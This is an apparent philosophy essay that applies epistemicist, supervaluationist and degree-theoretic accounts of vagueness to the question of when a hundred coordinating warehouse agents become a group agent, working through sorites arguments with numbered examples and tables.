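The edges of the borderline region are hidden too, since anyone who knew that knowledge begins at c = 63 and requires a margin of 10 could subtract and find the cutoff. If knowing that one knows requires the same margin, we know from c = 63 that the hundred are an agent, but we know that we know it only from c = 73.

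Critics doubt that a margin for error explains enough. Wright imagines a row of canes that differ in length by a sixteenth of an inch. Nobody can pick out by eye the last cane shorter than six feet, but anyone can find it with a tape measure. A margin for error depends on a method, so it doesn't show that a cutoff is unknowable by every method. An epistemicist can reply that we have no comparable instrument for measuring the use of a word. The explanation then depends on the claim that use is too complicated to trace. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, makes that claim more important by arguing that Williamson's case for margins fails where the relevant quantity could not easily have been different. If a designer has fixed c firmly at 60, for example, only the instability of the word's meaning can explain our ignorance.

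Pelletier and Stainton observe that if the meaning of "agent" constantly shifts in this way without anyone noticing, the word might mean one thing in the premises of an argument and something slightly different in the conclusion. Epistemicists would then have kept classical logic, but it would be hard to know when we are using it correctly.

### What could fix the number

Even if nobody can know the cutoff, something presumably makes it 53 rather than 54. Wright asks what in our attitudes, habits or dealings with tall people could make "tall" begin at some exact fraction of an inch, and regards the lack of any answer as the basic fault in epistemicism. The problem is at least as hard for "agent". The warehouse agents could share any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) sets of decisions, and if the word has a sharp cutoff, it sorts every one into agents and non-agents. People use "tall" every day, but few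 have ever used "group agent", and those who have disagree about whether companies qualify.

One of Williamson's replies that rely on use alone is that a word can have an exact meaning even if people hesitate to apply it. As Kennedy explains it, people may be responding to a precise property through a mechanism that gives no answer near the boundary, because answering there would produce many mistakes. This would explain our silence at c = 50, but it doesn't identify the precise property we are responding to.

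Weatherson (2003), in *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names*, describes another reply, in which Williamson adopts his opponents' theory of when use makes a sentence true, whatever it is, and adds that a meaningful sentence is false if nothing makes it true. Suppose a believer in indeterminacy concludes that use makes "The hundred are a group agent" true from c = 53 upwards and false up to c = 40, and leaves the cases in between open. Williamson counts the sentence as false in those cases, so the cutoff is at 53. One might object that use doesn't make "The hundred are not a group agent" true in those cases either, so it should also be false. Weatherson answers that the rule covers only simple sentences, and that a negation is true whenever the sentence it negates is false.

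The rule runs into trouble with names. It is unclear exactly which atoms belong to Kilimanjaro, so nothing makes it true that the mountain has one particular exact mass. By Williamson's rule, every sentence that gives it an exact mass is false, although the epistemicist thinks one of them must be true. Groups raise the same problem. If a company has either 40 or 41 members, depending on whether a long-serving contractor belongs, the rule makes both numbers wrong. Weatherson also mentions a more basic problem but sets it aside. Most believers in indeterminacy think it is unclear where the open cases begin and end, and if they are right, their theory has no exact 53 for Williamson to use.

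The world may help determine where the cutoff falls. Before people knew any chemistry, the word "water" already excluded a liquid that merely looked and tasted like water, because the word's meaning depended on a real division between substances. Philosophers call such a division a natural joint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if some boundaries are more "eligible for reference" than others, the environment can settle a boundary that speakers have not. A joint near c = 53 could make "agent" precise even though nobody chose that number.

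Evidence for a natural division would have to come from many kinds of group. Suppose that as coupling increased, the group of a hundred agents gained several abilities together: it began to correct its own mistakes, keep its goals when members changed, and behave in ways an observer could predict from those goals alone. Suppose also that this happened at the same point whatever order the decisions were shared in, and that companies and insect colonies showed a matching change. It would then be reasonable to think that "agent" picks out a real division. The thresholds measured in groups of language models are poor candidates because they concern agreement rather than agency and change with the model and the prompt. The two ends of the scale are also natural divisions, but a cutoff at c = 1 would count a hundred agents that share only their choice of packing tape as a group agent, and a cutoff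 at c = 100 would exclude a group that shares every decision except that one.

Speakers would also have to mean "agent" to follow the joint. Wright points out that people who talk about water intend the word to cover whatever the stuff turns out to be, and so leave its boundaries to be discovered. If learning of the joint would change biologists' and lawyers' minds about whether particular groups are agents, that would suggest they use "agent" in the same way. Otherwise, the joint would be real but "agent" would not refer to it.

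However, a joint would undermine the epistemicist's explanation of why we cannot know the cutoff. As Kennedy reports, Williamson allows that natural divisions can stabilise meaning, and takes vague words to be those that lack this support. With a joint at c = 53, small changes in use would not move the cutoff, so they could no longer explain why we cannot know it. Researchers could find the joint, and the hundred at c = 50 would be unclear only until they did, like the start of a snake's tail. For "agent" to have a permanently hidden cutoff, use alone has to select it, and it is hardest to understand how use could do this when there is no joint.

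Sorensen answers that nothing has to select the cutoff. Weatherson's *Review of "Vagueness and Contradiction"* (2003) explains the idea with a card that has the same sentence on both sides: "The sentence on the other side of this card is false." If both sentences have truth values, one is true and the other false, but nothing could make one true rather than the other, because whatever made one true would do the same for the other. Sorensen suggests that statements about borderline cases are also true or false without anything making them so, and that this is why nobody can know which they are. On Williamson's account, a more discerning mind than ours might locate the cutoff for "agent", but Sorensen thinks even God could not. Weatherson doubts whether this is still epistemicism, since vagueness would then consist in truths that nothing makes true, and our ignorance would only be a result.

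### Whether such a cutoff is credible

Many people reject epistemicism before they hear the arguments. It implies that there was a first second at which Buddha became a fat man, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and Contradiction* remarks. Dorr's *Vagueness Without Ignorance* makes the resistance more precise by comparing two questions we don't want to answer, whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full" and whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in our galaxy. Our reluctance seems to come from ignorance only in the second case, because someone who knew all the relevant facts would still not want to answer the question about the glass.

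An epistemicist will say that this assumes the point at issue. If there is a fact about whether the glass is pretty full, someone who doesn't know it doesn't know all the relevant facts. Someone can know every warehouse's settings and every ruling of the shared procedure without knowing exactly which groups "agent" applies to. Epistemicists add that hidden cutoffs surprise us because we overestimate how much speakers decide what their words mean.

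Deliberate vagueness is harder for epistemicists to explain. Suppose a designer tells the warehouse agents to share "roughly half" of their decisions. She seems to have left the limits loose on purpose. Wright argues that an epistemicist must instead credit her with an exact intention, such as to have them share between 44 and 57 kinds of decision, even though she does not know those limits and never could. Speakers who use "water" at least intend there to be something to find out, whereas the designer has no such intention and would not know what to look for.

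Wright quotes Williamson as saying that classical logic is so much simpler and more successful than its competitors that it would be sensible to accept the epistemic view even if it faced objections nobody could fault. The strength of this argument depends on whether the competitors can avoid hidden boundaries themselves.

### Hidden boundaries in rival theories

MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, argues that many rivals of epistemicism also have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. Suppose a theorist says that "The hundred are a group agent" is false up to c = 40, true from c = 66 and neither in between. There are then sharp steps at 41 and 66, and we can no more find these than we could find a single cutoff at 53. If the sentence instead becomes true by degrees, there is still a first value of c at which it is completely true, and nobody knows that value either. Both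 theorists have to explain why we cannot locate their boundaries. Once they have an explanation, MacFarlane says, they might as well accept that every sentence is true or false and keep the simpler logic.

This doesn't make epistemicism easier to believe, but it changes what its opponents have to avoid. MacFarlane wants to avoid hidden boundaries altogether, and his argument against them starts from communication. When people assert something, they intend their hearers to recognise what they are asserting. They also have considerable freedom in how they use vague words. Given a row of apples from 52 to 92 millimetres across, one speaker may ask for "the large apple", meaning the biggest, and another for "a few of the large apples". Neither has an exact threshold in mind, so neither can intend anyone to recognise one. Even if context fixed a threshold that nobody could know, it would play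 no part in what they told their hearers.

MacFarlane's alternative is that speakers agree only on limits for what counts as large, and narrow them as they talk. If someone calls an 84-millimetre apple large and nobody objects, then apples at least that big count as large for the rest of the conversation. The speakers have made a plan for using the word rather than discovered something about it. MacFarlane supports this with evidence from how people talk. With the apples in full view, "We could count this one as large" sounds natural, but "This one might be large" sounds odd. The view also lets us say that every apple is either large or not large, so MacFarlane can keep classical logic without a hidden cutoff.

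It is uncertain how far this applies to "agent". MacFarlane discusses adjectives such as "tall" and "large", whose thresholds speakers move to suit their purposes. Two engineers planning repairs might agree to count the hundred as one agent at c = 50 for the afternoon. A court deciding whether the hundred are responsible for a ruined shipment would probably not feel free to choose a threshold in this way. If "agent" has a use whose standard doesn't change with the conversation, the epistemicist can reply that speakers understand one another by thinking of the cutoff as "the threshold for being an agent, whatever it is". MacFarlane allows this answer for words with a fixed threshold.

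## Supervaluationism: many acceptable ways to draw the line

Supervaluationists hold that "agent" has no exact cutoff. Our use of the word settles that the hundred warehouse agents are not a group agent at c = 0 and are one at c = 100, but it leaves open where the change happens. Fine (1975) gave the view its classic form in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. He describes vagueness as "deficiency of meaning" and illustrates it with an invented word, "nice", which applies to numbers above 15 and fails to apply to numbers below 13. The definition has no rule for 14, so it is neither true nor false that 14 is nice, and there is no hidden fact about 14.

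One could complete the definition by adding a rule. Such a way of making a vague word exact is called a precisification, and it is admissible if it respects the word's clear cases and its links to other words. A statement is supertrue if it is true on every admissible precisification and superfalse if it is false on every one. Otherwise it has no truth value. *Vagueness & Modality* (Litland and Yli-Vakkuri 2016) gives the example "New College is in Oxford". Oxford has no exact edge, but the sentence is supertrue because the college lies inside every admissible boundary. Fine identifies truth with supertruth, on the principle that "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

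### Twenty-one thresholds

Suppose "group agent" has 21 admissible precisifications, one for each whole-number threshold from 43 to 63. At c = 50, the hundred are a group agent on the eight with thresholds from 43 to 50, but not on the other thirteen.

| Kinds of decision shared | Precisifications on which the hundred are a group agent | "The hundred are a group agent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 42 | None | Superfalse |
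| 43 to 62 | From 1 (at 43) to 20 (at 62) | Neither |
| 63 to 100 | All 21 | Supertrue |

The borderline cases are the same as in the epistemicist's example, but on Fine's theory none of the 21 thresholds is the real one.

The sentence "Some step is the first at which the hundred are a group agent" is supertrue, because every precisification has a first step. But no step is first on more than one precisification, so no sentence that names the first step is supertrue. The second premise of the sorites argument, that no step makes the difference, is superfalse. Fine suggests that we find it plausible because the step that makes it false differs between precisifications. Of the hundred steps, 79 make no difference on any precisification and each of the other 21 makes a difference on only one, so no step is a clear counterexample.

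Fine adds an operator, "definitely" or "determinately". "Determinately, P" is true if P is true on every admissible precisification. In a borderline case, neither "Determinately, P" nor "Determinately, not P" is true. It is determinate that some step is the first, but no step is determinately the first.

### Links between words

Fine's main argument for the theory concerns links between vague words. Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". It is unsettled whether the blob is pink and small, but it is false that it is pink and red, because no acceptable way of drawing the lines makes it both. Fine points out that this difference cannot be explained if the status of an "and" sentence depends only on the status of its parts, since all the parts are equally unsettled.

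The same thing happens with groups. Suppose that at c = 50 the hundred are also a borderline case of a large organisation. Then it is unsettled whether they are both a group agent and a large organisation. But it is superfalse that they are both a group agent and an aggregate, because an aggregate is by definition not an agent, so any precisification that moves the line for "group agent" also moves it for "aggregate".

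Being an agent is similarly linked to having goals. "Has goals" is vague too, but on List and Pettit's account nothing is an agent without goals. A precisification could have goals begin at c = 45 and agency at c = 55, but not the other way round. At c = 50 it may be unsettled whether the hundred have goals and whether they are an agent, but it is settled that they are not an agent without goals. Some links involve only one word. For example, if the hundred count as an agent at c = 50, they must also count as one at c = 51, provided the procedure works equally well.

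*Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (Varzi 2007) reports an objection from David Sanford and, later, Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore, who doubt that exact meanings nobody uses can reveal anything about a vague word. Having borderline cases seems to be part of the meaning of "small", and every precisification removes them. Fine holds that the ways of making a word more precise already belong to its meaning. Someone who understands "agent" knows that the line for agency can't come before the line for goals, even if she has never drawn either.

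### When theories of agency disagree

All 21 precisifications count shared decisions, which assumes that some such measure of organisation is the right thing to count. Fine officially leaves undefined what makes a precisification admissible. Keefe's *Theories of Vagueness* (2000) was the first book-length defence of supervaluationism. According to Weatherson's *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* (2003), Keefe also says little about admissibility, except that a precisification must respect the links between words and that "admissible" is itself vague. People rarely disagree about what to measure when they call someone tall, but they disagree about what makes something an agent. Velasquez, who thinks that only conscious minds literally have intentions, would reject all 21 precisifications.

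Suppose we admit a twenty-second precisification, on which a group is an agent only if the group itself is conscious, and that the hundred never become conscious as a group. They are then never a group agent on this precisification, so "The hundred are a group agent" is not supertrue even at c = 100. It is also no longer supertrue that some step is the first at which they are a group agent, because this precisification has no such step. Neither the second premise of the sorites argument nor its conclusion is superfalse any longer. The paradox disappears only because the series no longer contains any clear cases of a group agent.

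A supervaluationist could exclude the extra precisification on the grounds that it gets clear cases wrong, but Velasquez disputes whether a well-run corporation is a clear case. The supervaluationist could instead admit both kinds of precisification, treating "agent" like the old word for whale oil, and accept that all corporations are borderline agents.

Admitting both kinds is reasonable only if past usage of "agent" is neutral between them. If it isn't, one kind changes the word's meaning, which Fine distinguishes from making it more precise. So it is safer to keep to List and Pettit's sense and use precisifications only for what that sense leaves unsettled. Even then, the 21 thresholds are a simplification, because other admissible precisifications might give more weight to decisions about money than to decisions about packing tape.

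### How many agents there are

If the members are still agents at c = 50, there are 101 agents on eight precisifications and 100 on thirteen. It is supertrue that there are either 100 or 101, but neither number is right on every precisification. Litland and Yli-Vakkuri find such cases unproblematic. If nothing definitely belongs to a kind, but something does not definitely fail to belong to it, it is borderline whether anything of that kind exists, and we can attribute the vagueness to the word for the kind.

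Counting objects in general is harder than counting agents. *The Argument from Vagueness* (2010) considers a hammer's handle and head that are a borderline case of composing something, so that there are either two objects or three. "There are exactly 101 agents" contains the vague word "agent", but "There are exactly two concrete objects" seems to contain no vague word, so it is unclear what a precisification would make exact.

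Unclear membership can also make it unclear how many agents there are. Suppose a singer and a drummer have a duo with its own budget and plans, and the drummer has partly left. If "member" still covers the drummer, there are three agents: the two musicians and the duo. Otherwise there is no duo, and the musicians are the only agents.

In larger groups, unclear membership seems to produce too many agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* illustrates the puzzle with a cloud. Many slightly different objects in the same part of the sky have an equally good claim to be the cloud, but if all of them are clouds, there are millions where there seemed to be one. A company with 40 clear members and three long-serving contractors who are borderline members raises the same puzzle. Including or excluding each contractor gives eight candidate groups. All eight seem to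 follow the same procedures and pursue the same goals, so if one is an agent, it is hard to see why the others are not.

López de Sa summarises two answers that David Lewis gave to a version of this puzzle about a cat. One is that exactly one candidate is a cat, though it is indeterminate which. For the company, this means that each precisification of "member" selects one of the eight candidates, so it is supertrue that there is exactly one company. Lewis's other answer is that all the candidates are cats but are so nearly identical that they are almost one. Likewise, any two candidates for the company share at least 40 members.

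McKinnon (2002), in *Supervaluations and the problem of the many*, argues that precisifications do not solve the puzzle and the epistemicist's solution fails for the same reasons. Jones (2010), in *Too Many Cats*, objects that Lewis's approach merely prevents us from stating the puzzle, and that it does not extend to things that refer to themselves. Companies seem to refer to themselves, for example when a board announces "We will enter the market". If all eight candidates make the announcement, each apparently refers to itself, and the vagueness in how outsiders use the company's name does not solve this problem.

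Jones proposes instead that several overlapping portions of matter can make up one ordinary object at the same time. A similar answer is attractive for companies, because a company survives hiring and resignations and so is not identical to any exact list of members. Eight such lists can therefore correspond to one company.

### A first step that is no particular step

Critics find it hard to accept that some step makes the hundred a group agent if no particular step does. They raise the same objection to "Either the hundred are a group agent or they are not", which is supertrue at c = 50 although neither half is. Jamie Tappenden, whom Varzi cites, jokingly calls this the "objection from upper-case letters", because critics emphatically insist that EITHER one half OR the other must be true.

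Fine replies that the critics confuse two notions of truth. On any single precisification, every sentence is true or false, and a true "or" sentence has a true half. Supertruth allows sentences without a truth value, and an "or" sentence can be supertrue when neither half is. Fine compares this to ambiguity. If John went to a river bank to fish, "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both meanings of "bank", but neither half is true on both. Keefe also distinguishes the truth of a general claim from the truth of an instance. As Weatherson reports, Keefe adds that pragmatic theories may explain why people are unwilling to assert the general claim even though it is true.

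The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this is honest, since supervaluationists assert that there is a threshold and then add that there isn't really a sharp one. But the addition need not contradict the assertion, just as someone can owe a friend a book without owing any particular book. The drawback is that most people expect "some step" to guarantee a step that someone could in principle identify, and under supervaluationism it doesn't. Accepting this is easier than accepting an exact threshold when we can't point to anything that determines it, but it is still a departure from ordinary reasoning.

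Supervaluationists also have to reject the disquotational principle that Williamson used against gaps. Together with "Either P or not P", it implies that either "P" or "not P" is true, so there would be no gap at c = 50. Keefe denies that the principle always holds but accepts that P and "'P' is true" each follow from the other. Fine recognises a second notion of truth that obeys the principle and is as vague as the sentences it applies to. A sentence is true in the ordinary sense if it is determinately true in this second sense.

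### Reasoning with "determinately"

Every precisification obeys classical logic, so all the logical truths of classical logic are supertrue. But some classical rules of reasoning fail once the language contains "determinately". Consider this argument about the hundred at c = 50:

1. Either they are a group agent or they are not.
2. From "They are a group agent", it follows that the question has a determinate answer.
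3. From "They are not a group agent", it follows that the question has a determinate answer.
4. Therefore, the question has a determinate answer.

Supervaluationists usually define an argument as valid if supertrue premises guarantee a supertrue conclusion. The first three lines are then correct, since anything supertrue is determinately true. But the conclusion is false, so proof by cases fails.

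Incurvati and Schlöder (2021), in *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism*, give similar counterexamples to other rules. "Determinately P" follows from "P", so classical logic would let us assert "If P, then determinately P". At c = 50 this is false on the eight precisifications that count the hundred as an agent. Classical logic would also let us reason from "They are not determinately a group agent" to "They are not a group agent", which would mean that no borderline case is a group agent.

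Fine accepts these results. To assert that the hundred are an agent is to assert that they are determinately one, but to assert that they are not an agent is to assert more than that they are not determinately one. Under Keefe's replacement rules, if Q follows from P, we may conclude only "If determinately P, then Q". Weatherson objects that these rules are too weak to prove even "If P, then P".

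Varzi prefers to redefine validity, so that an argument is valid if, on each precisification, its conclusion is true whenever its premises are all true. "Determinately P" then no longer follows from "P", and the classical rules survive. Williamson considers this unfaithful to supervaluationism because the definition does not use supertruth. Varzi replies that people often have to reason from premises that have no definite truth value. To work out what the hundred would owe, a judge might suppose that they are an agent without supposing that they are a clear case of one. This counts in favour of Varzi's definition. Incurvati and Schlöder keep the usual definition and instead restrict the inferences people may make within a supposition.

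### Which precisifications are admissible

The list of 21 thresholds has hidden boundaries of the kind MacFarlane describes, since nothing seems to explain why it stops at 63 rather than 64. To avoid them, supervaluationists have to allow for higher-order vagueness, which is vagueness about which cases are borderline.

Fine and Keefe allow "admissible" to be vague. Suppose there are three ways to make it exact, admitting thresholds from 44 to 62, from 43 to 63 and from 42 to 64. The hundred are determinately a group agent from c = 62, 63 or 64, depending on which way we choose. At c = 62 and c = 63, it is unsettled whether they are determinately a group agent or a borderline case. But the three ranges also have exact ends, so the problem returns. Fine represents further levels with sets of precisifications, sets of those sets and so on, and finds no natural place to stop. Fine also admits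 that the whole structure yields a precise notion of truth, on which anything borderline at any level counts as clearly borderline. The only alternative Fine sees is that the set of admissible precisifications is intrinsically vague.

Keefe denies that there is a precise and unique set of admissible precisifications, the acceptable ways of making a vague term exact. Weatherson answers that "admissible" is itself vague, and that each way of making it exact yields exactly one set. Keefe counts a claim as true if it holds on every acceptable way of making its terms exact, so she should accept that there is exactly one set. She could reply that no particular set is determinately the right one. But supervaluationists already say this about the cutoff in a series of gradually changing cases, where they hold that there is a first step past the line but that no particular step is determinately the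 first. Anyone who rejected that reply has no reason to accept the same reply about sets.

Delia Graff Fara's *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003) raises another difficulty, which Varzi sets out. If there are no sharp boundaries, no determinate agent should come right next to a determinate non-agent. The same should hold for "determinately an agent", "determinately determinately an agent" and so on. But at c = 0 the hundred are determinately not an agent. So at c = 1 they are not determinately an agent, and this is itself determinate. At c = 2, then, they are not determinately determinately an agent. After a hundred steps, at c = 100, they are not determinately an agent, with "determinately" repeated a hundred times. Yet they are an agent at c = 100, and adding "determinately" to that claim a hundred times gives the opposite result.

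Varzi's definition of validity blocks this argument because it doesn't let people add "determinately" freely. Incurvati and Schlöder want to keep that step, and note that Elia Zardini has derived a similar paradox without it. They instead give up the general principle that if "P" and "If P, then Q" are both determinate, so is "Q", though they still let people infer the conclusion from premises they assert. Giving up the principle is a major concession because, as Magidor observes in *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness*, it follows directly from the supervaluationist definition of "definite".

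In *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, Wright (2010) argues that higher-order vagueness does not exist and that people believe in it because they misunderstand ordinary vagueness. Even if this is true, a supervaluationist with a fixed list of 21 thresholds would still have an exact boundary at 63.

Fine has since given up supervaluationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fine (2020) no longer thinks a single case can be borderline by itself. Someone who goes through the warehouse series one case at a time must suspend judgment somewhere, but there is no particular value of c at which she must. On this view, the garden group could be a borderline agent only relative to a range of groups. Fine still holds that nobody can deny "Either the garden group is an agent or it is not", but he denies that every group in a series either is an agent or is not, since that would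 imply a sharp cutoff. This requires a new logic, and Williamson objects that it rules out more innocent inferences than even intuitionism does, an established rival to classical logic.

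## Degrees of truth: "it is an agent" as partly true

Supervaluationists give "The hundred are a group agent" no truth value at either c = 43 or c = 62, even though the hundred are one shared decision past a clear non-case at 43 and one short of a clear case at 62. Degree theorists give every statement a value from 0 to 1, and they give this one a higher value at 62 because they think it is much closer to the truth there.

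Goguen (1969) gave an early version in *The logic of inexact concepts*, building on Lotfi Zadeh's theory of fuzzy sets, which things can partly belong to. The philosopher Kenton Machina defended another version in the 1970s, and Smith (2008) defends the view at book length in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*.

Suppose the sentence's degree of truth is 0 up to c = 42, then rises by 1/21 with each extra shared decision until it reaches 1 at c = 63 and stays there. At c = 53 it is 11/21, slightly more than half. Whether the group itself has some measurable amount of agency is a separate question.

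The usual rules for compound sentences are:

- "Not A" has the value 1 − A.
- "A and B" has the lower of the two values.
- "A or B" has the higher of the two values.
- "If A, then B" has the value 1 if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise it falls short of 1 by the difference between them. As a formula, its value is min(1, 1 − A + B).

The last rule comes from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. When every value is 0 or 1, all four rules agree with classical logic.

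### How the sorites argument loses truth

One argument runs backwards from c = 63, where the hundred are clearly a group agent. Its first step, "If the hundred are a group agent at c = 63, they are a group agent at c = 62", has the value 1 − 1 + 20/21 = 20/21. The step from 53 to 52 has the value 1 − 11/21 + 10/21 = 20/21. All 21 steps from 63 down to 42 have this same value, and the steps outside this range have the value 1.

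We accept each step because it is nearly true. But a conditional with the value 20/21 allows its conclusion to be 1/21 less true than its starting point. The value of "The hundred are a group agent" therefore drops to 20/21 at c = 62, 19/21 at c = 61, and 0 after 21 steps, so the steps together lead from a complete truth to a complete falsehood.

The general premise, that one decision fewer never makes the difference, has the value of its least true instance, which is again 20/21. This explains why the premise is so tempting. But the argument applies it 21 times, so two premises with the values 1 and 20/21 lead to a conclusion with the value 0. A degree theorist can still call the argument valid if validity only requires that completely true premises guarantee a completely true conclusion. The argument is invalid if validity requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true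 premise.

Rejecting the general premise no longer commits anyone to a sharp cutoff. MacFarlane explains in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* that when a sentence leads to a contradiction, we can conclude only that it is less than completely true, and its negation may be too. By the rules for "and" and "or", the sentence "At some step the hundred go from not being a group agent to being one" is true to degree 11/21.

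MacFarlane adds that degrees can explain why we feel pulled both ways about borderline cases. "It is true that the hundred are a group agent" should have the same value as "The hundred are a group agent", so at c = 53 calling the sentence true is about as correct as calling it false. Degree theorists can thus keep the disquotational principle, which supervaluationists have to reject. They can also answer Williamson's argument against gaps. Its first line, that neither the sentence nor its negation is true, has the value 10/21 at c = 53, so nobody who accepts these rules has to assert it.

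Sorensen's argument from head starts is also much weaker if truth comes in degrees. Degree theorists can say that, while both sets are borderline, "This set is a group agent" is very slightly truer of the set that started first, so its tiny lead makes only a tiny difference in truth.

### Contradictions that are nearly half true

The rules have strange results for compound sentences. At c = 53, "The hundred are a group agent" has the value 11/21 and its negation 10/21. The contradiction "The hundred are a group agent and they are not a group agent" therefore has the value 10/21, and "Either they are a group agent or they are not", which is true by a law of classical logic, has the only slightly higher value of 11/21.

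The fact that people say "It is and it isn't" about borderline cases might help defend the first result, but it doesn't help with an example that MacFarlane adapts from Keefe, about a taller and a shorter man who are both borderline tall. In a warehouse version, suppose one set of warehouses is at c = 53 and an otherwise identical set is at c = 52. "Both sets are group agents" and "The set at 52 is a group agent and the set at 53 is not" both have the value 10/21, although no sensible standard could count the less coupled set as an agent and exclude the other. As with Fine's pink and red blob, the rule for "and" doesn't account for the connection between the parts.

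The rule for "or" makes an "or" sentence only as true as its truer half, and it has a similar fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people hedge when they are unsure how to classify something, as in "Either you are tall or of average height". The hedged sentence is easier to assert than either half, but a degree theorist cannot explain this by saying it is truer than both.

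Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, replies that philosophers have rebutted such objections several times since the 1970s. His own theory reduces the problem by redefining validity. A sentence is good enough to reason from if its value is above 0.5, and good enough to assert if its value is at least 0.5. An argument is valid if, whenever all its premises are good enough to reason from, its conclusion is good enough to assert. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth*, show that this definition yields exactly classical logic for ordinary sentences. A contradiction never has a value above 0.5, so it is never good enough to reason from.

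However, Smith also replaces Łukasiewicz's conditional with "not A or B", which changes the values of the steps. The step from 63 to 62 still has the value 20/21, but the step from 53 to 52 has only 10/21 and is the only one not good enough to assert. Nearness to truth therefore cannot explain why we accept that step, so Smith has to explain the appeal of the sorites in some other way.

In *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of the book, Williams (2011) finds that this logic conflicts with Smith's account of belief. Smith thinks that someone who knows a sentence is half true should be half confident of it. At c = 53, a well-informed person should then be 10/21 confident that the hundred both are and are not a group agent. But logic normally requires us to reject contradictions outright. If it doesn't here, then Smith has kept the rules of classical logic, but they no longer constrain belief in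 the usual way.

### Edgington's verities

Dorothy Edgington's *Vagueness by degrees* (1997) avoids these contradictions by giving degrees the structure of probabilities. It assigns each sentence a "verity", or degree of closeness to clear truth. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains how the verities of compound sentences depend on conditional verities. The conditional verity of B given A is the value B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by this conditional verity.

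Suppose "The hundred are a group agent" has the same values as before. If we decide to count them as a group agent at c = 53, the values for the cases below 53 rise in proportion, and the value at 52 becomes 10/11. "They are a group agent at 53 and at 52" then has verity 11/21 × 10/11 = 10/21. If we count them as a group agent at 52, we must also count them as one at 53, so "They are a group agent at 52 but not at 53" has verity 0. "They are and are not a group agent at 53" also has verity 0, because once we count them as a group agent at 53, the claim that they are not one there has value 0.

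| Sentence | Value by the fuzzy rules | Verity |
|---|---|---|
| They are a group agent at 53 | 11/21 | 11/21 |
| They are and are not a group agent at 53 | 10/21 | 0 |
| They are or are not a group agent at 53 | 11/21 | 1 |
| They are a group agent at 52 but not at 53 | 10/21 | 0 |
| One decision fewer never makes the difference | 20/21 | 0 |

Edgington compares the sorites with the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in her book but writes in the preface that it surely contains a mistake. Her small doubts about each sentence add up to a large doubt about the whole. The doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument can be as large as the sum of the doubts about its premises, so ten premises with a probability of 0.9 each can lead to a conclusion with a probability of 0. Verities obey the same rule, so the conclusion's verity can fall short of 1 by no more than the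 sum of the premises' shortfalls.

For the warehouses, the total shortfall depends on how we read the steps. If the step from 63 to 62 means "It is not the case that they are a group agent at 63 and not at 62", its verity falls short of 1 by 1/21, and so does that of every other step down to 42. The 21 shortfalls add up to 1, which is just enough to allow a conclusion with verity 0.

If each step is instead read as a conditional whose value is its conditional verity, the shortfalls are 1/21, 1/20, 1/19 and so on, up to 1/2 and finally 1. They add up to about 3.65, which is more than enough. But the last step, from 43 to 42, has verity 0, because the hundred are clearly not an agent at 42 even if we decide to count them as one at 43. A theorist who wants every step to be nearly true should therefore prefer the first reading.

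On either reading, the general premise has verity 0. Keefe thinks this is a serious problem, since most people find the general premise as convincing as any of its instances. Edgington regards the separate steps as more basic, but we have never considered most of them separately. We accept each one because a single shared decision seems too small to matter, and that reason supports the general premise directly. By contrast, the author in the preface paradox is not tempted to believe that everything in her book is true. Łukasiewicz's rules do better, since they make the general premise nearly true.

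They may also do better with unconnected sentences. MacFarlane describes two coins, one borderline shiny and the other borderline old. If each description is half true, multiplying makes "The first is shiny and the second is old" only a quarter true, yet it seems reasonable to half-believe it. Multiplying ten such descriptions would give less than a thousandth. But it is hard to be sure how true the sentence about the coins is, whereas a less coupled group clearly cannot be an agent if a more coupled one is not. The connected cases are therefore better evidence, and they favour Edgington.

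It is less clear what verities measure. Douven and Decock (2017) say in *What Verities May Be* that Edgington doesn't explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. Williams recommends a related theory that combines supervaluationism with degrees of truth. In its simplest version, a sentence's degree of truth is the proportion of precisifications on which it is true. At c = 53, the hundred are a group agent on 11 of the 21 precisifications, so "it is an agent" is true to degree 11/21. The contradiction is true on none, so its degree is 0. This explains where the degrees come from, but it assumes that every precisification counts equally.

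### Why 11/21 and not 12/21?

All these theories seem far too exact. Nothing in how people use "agent" appears to make the sentence 11/21 true at c = 53 rather than 12/21. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) traces the phrase "artificial precision" to a 1979 discussion by the philosopher Susan Haack. A hidden boundary of the kind MacFarlane describes also remains, between 62 and 63 shared decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Mark Sainsbury's complaint that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", which applies here because a theorist who objected to one unexplained boundary now has a boundary for every degree.

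One reply is that the numbers belong to a model. Cook (2002), in *Vagueness and mathematical precision*, distinguishes the parts of a model that represent something real from artefacts, which only make the model easier to use. For example, a wooden model of a ship may have the right proportions even though the ship is not made of wood. Likewise, the difference between 11/21 and 12/21 at c = 53 may be an artefact, and so may the exact point at which the value first falls below 1.

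The reply works only if neighbouring cases really are close together in truth, even if their exact values are artefacts of the model. If only the order of the cases were real, so that the sentence is truer at 53 than at 52, then a model that assigned 0.99 at 53 and 0.01 at 52, with tiny differences everywhere else, would be just as good. But in that model one step makes nearly all the difference, so a degree theorist could no longer explain the sorites by many small losses of truth.

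Smith defines vagueness by this fact. Under his closeness principle, a term is vague if, whenever two things are very similar in the respects relevant to it, the sentences applying it to them are very similar in truth. This is weaker than tolerance, which would require the two sentences to have the same truth value. If there were an epistemicist's cutoff at 53, the truth value would jump from 0 to 1 between 52 and 53, so "group agent" would not be vague in Smith's sense.

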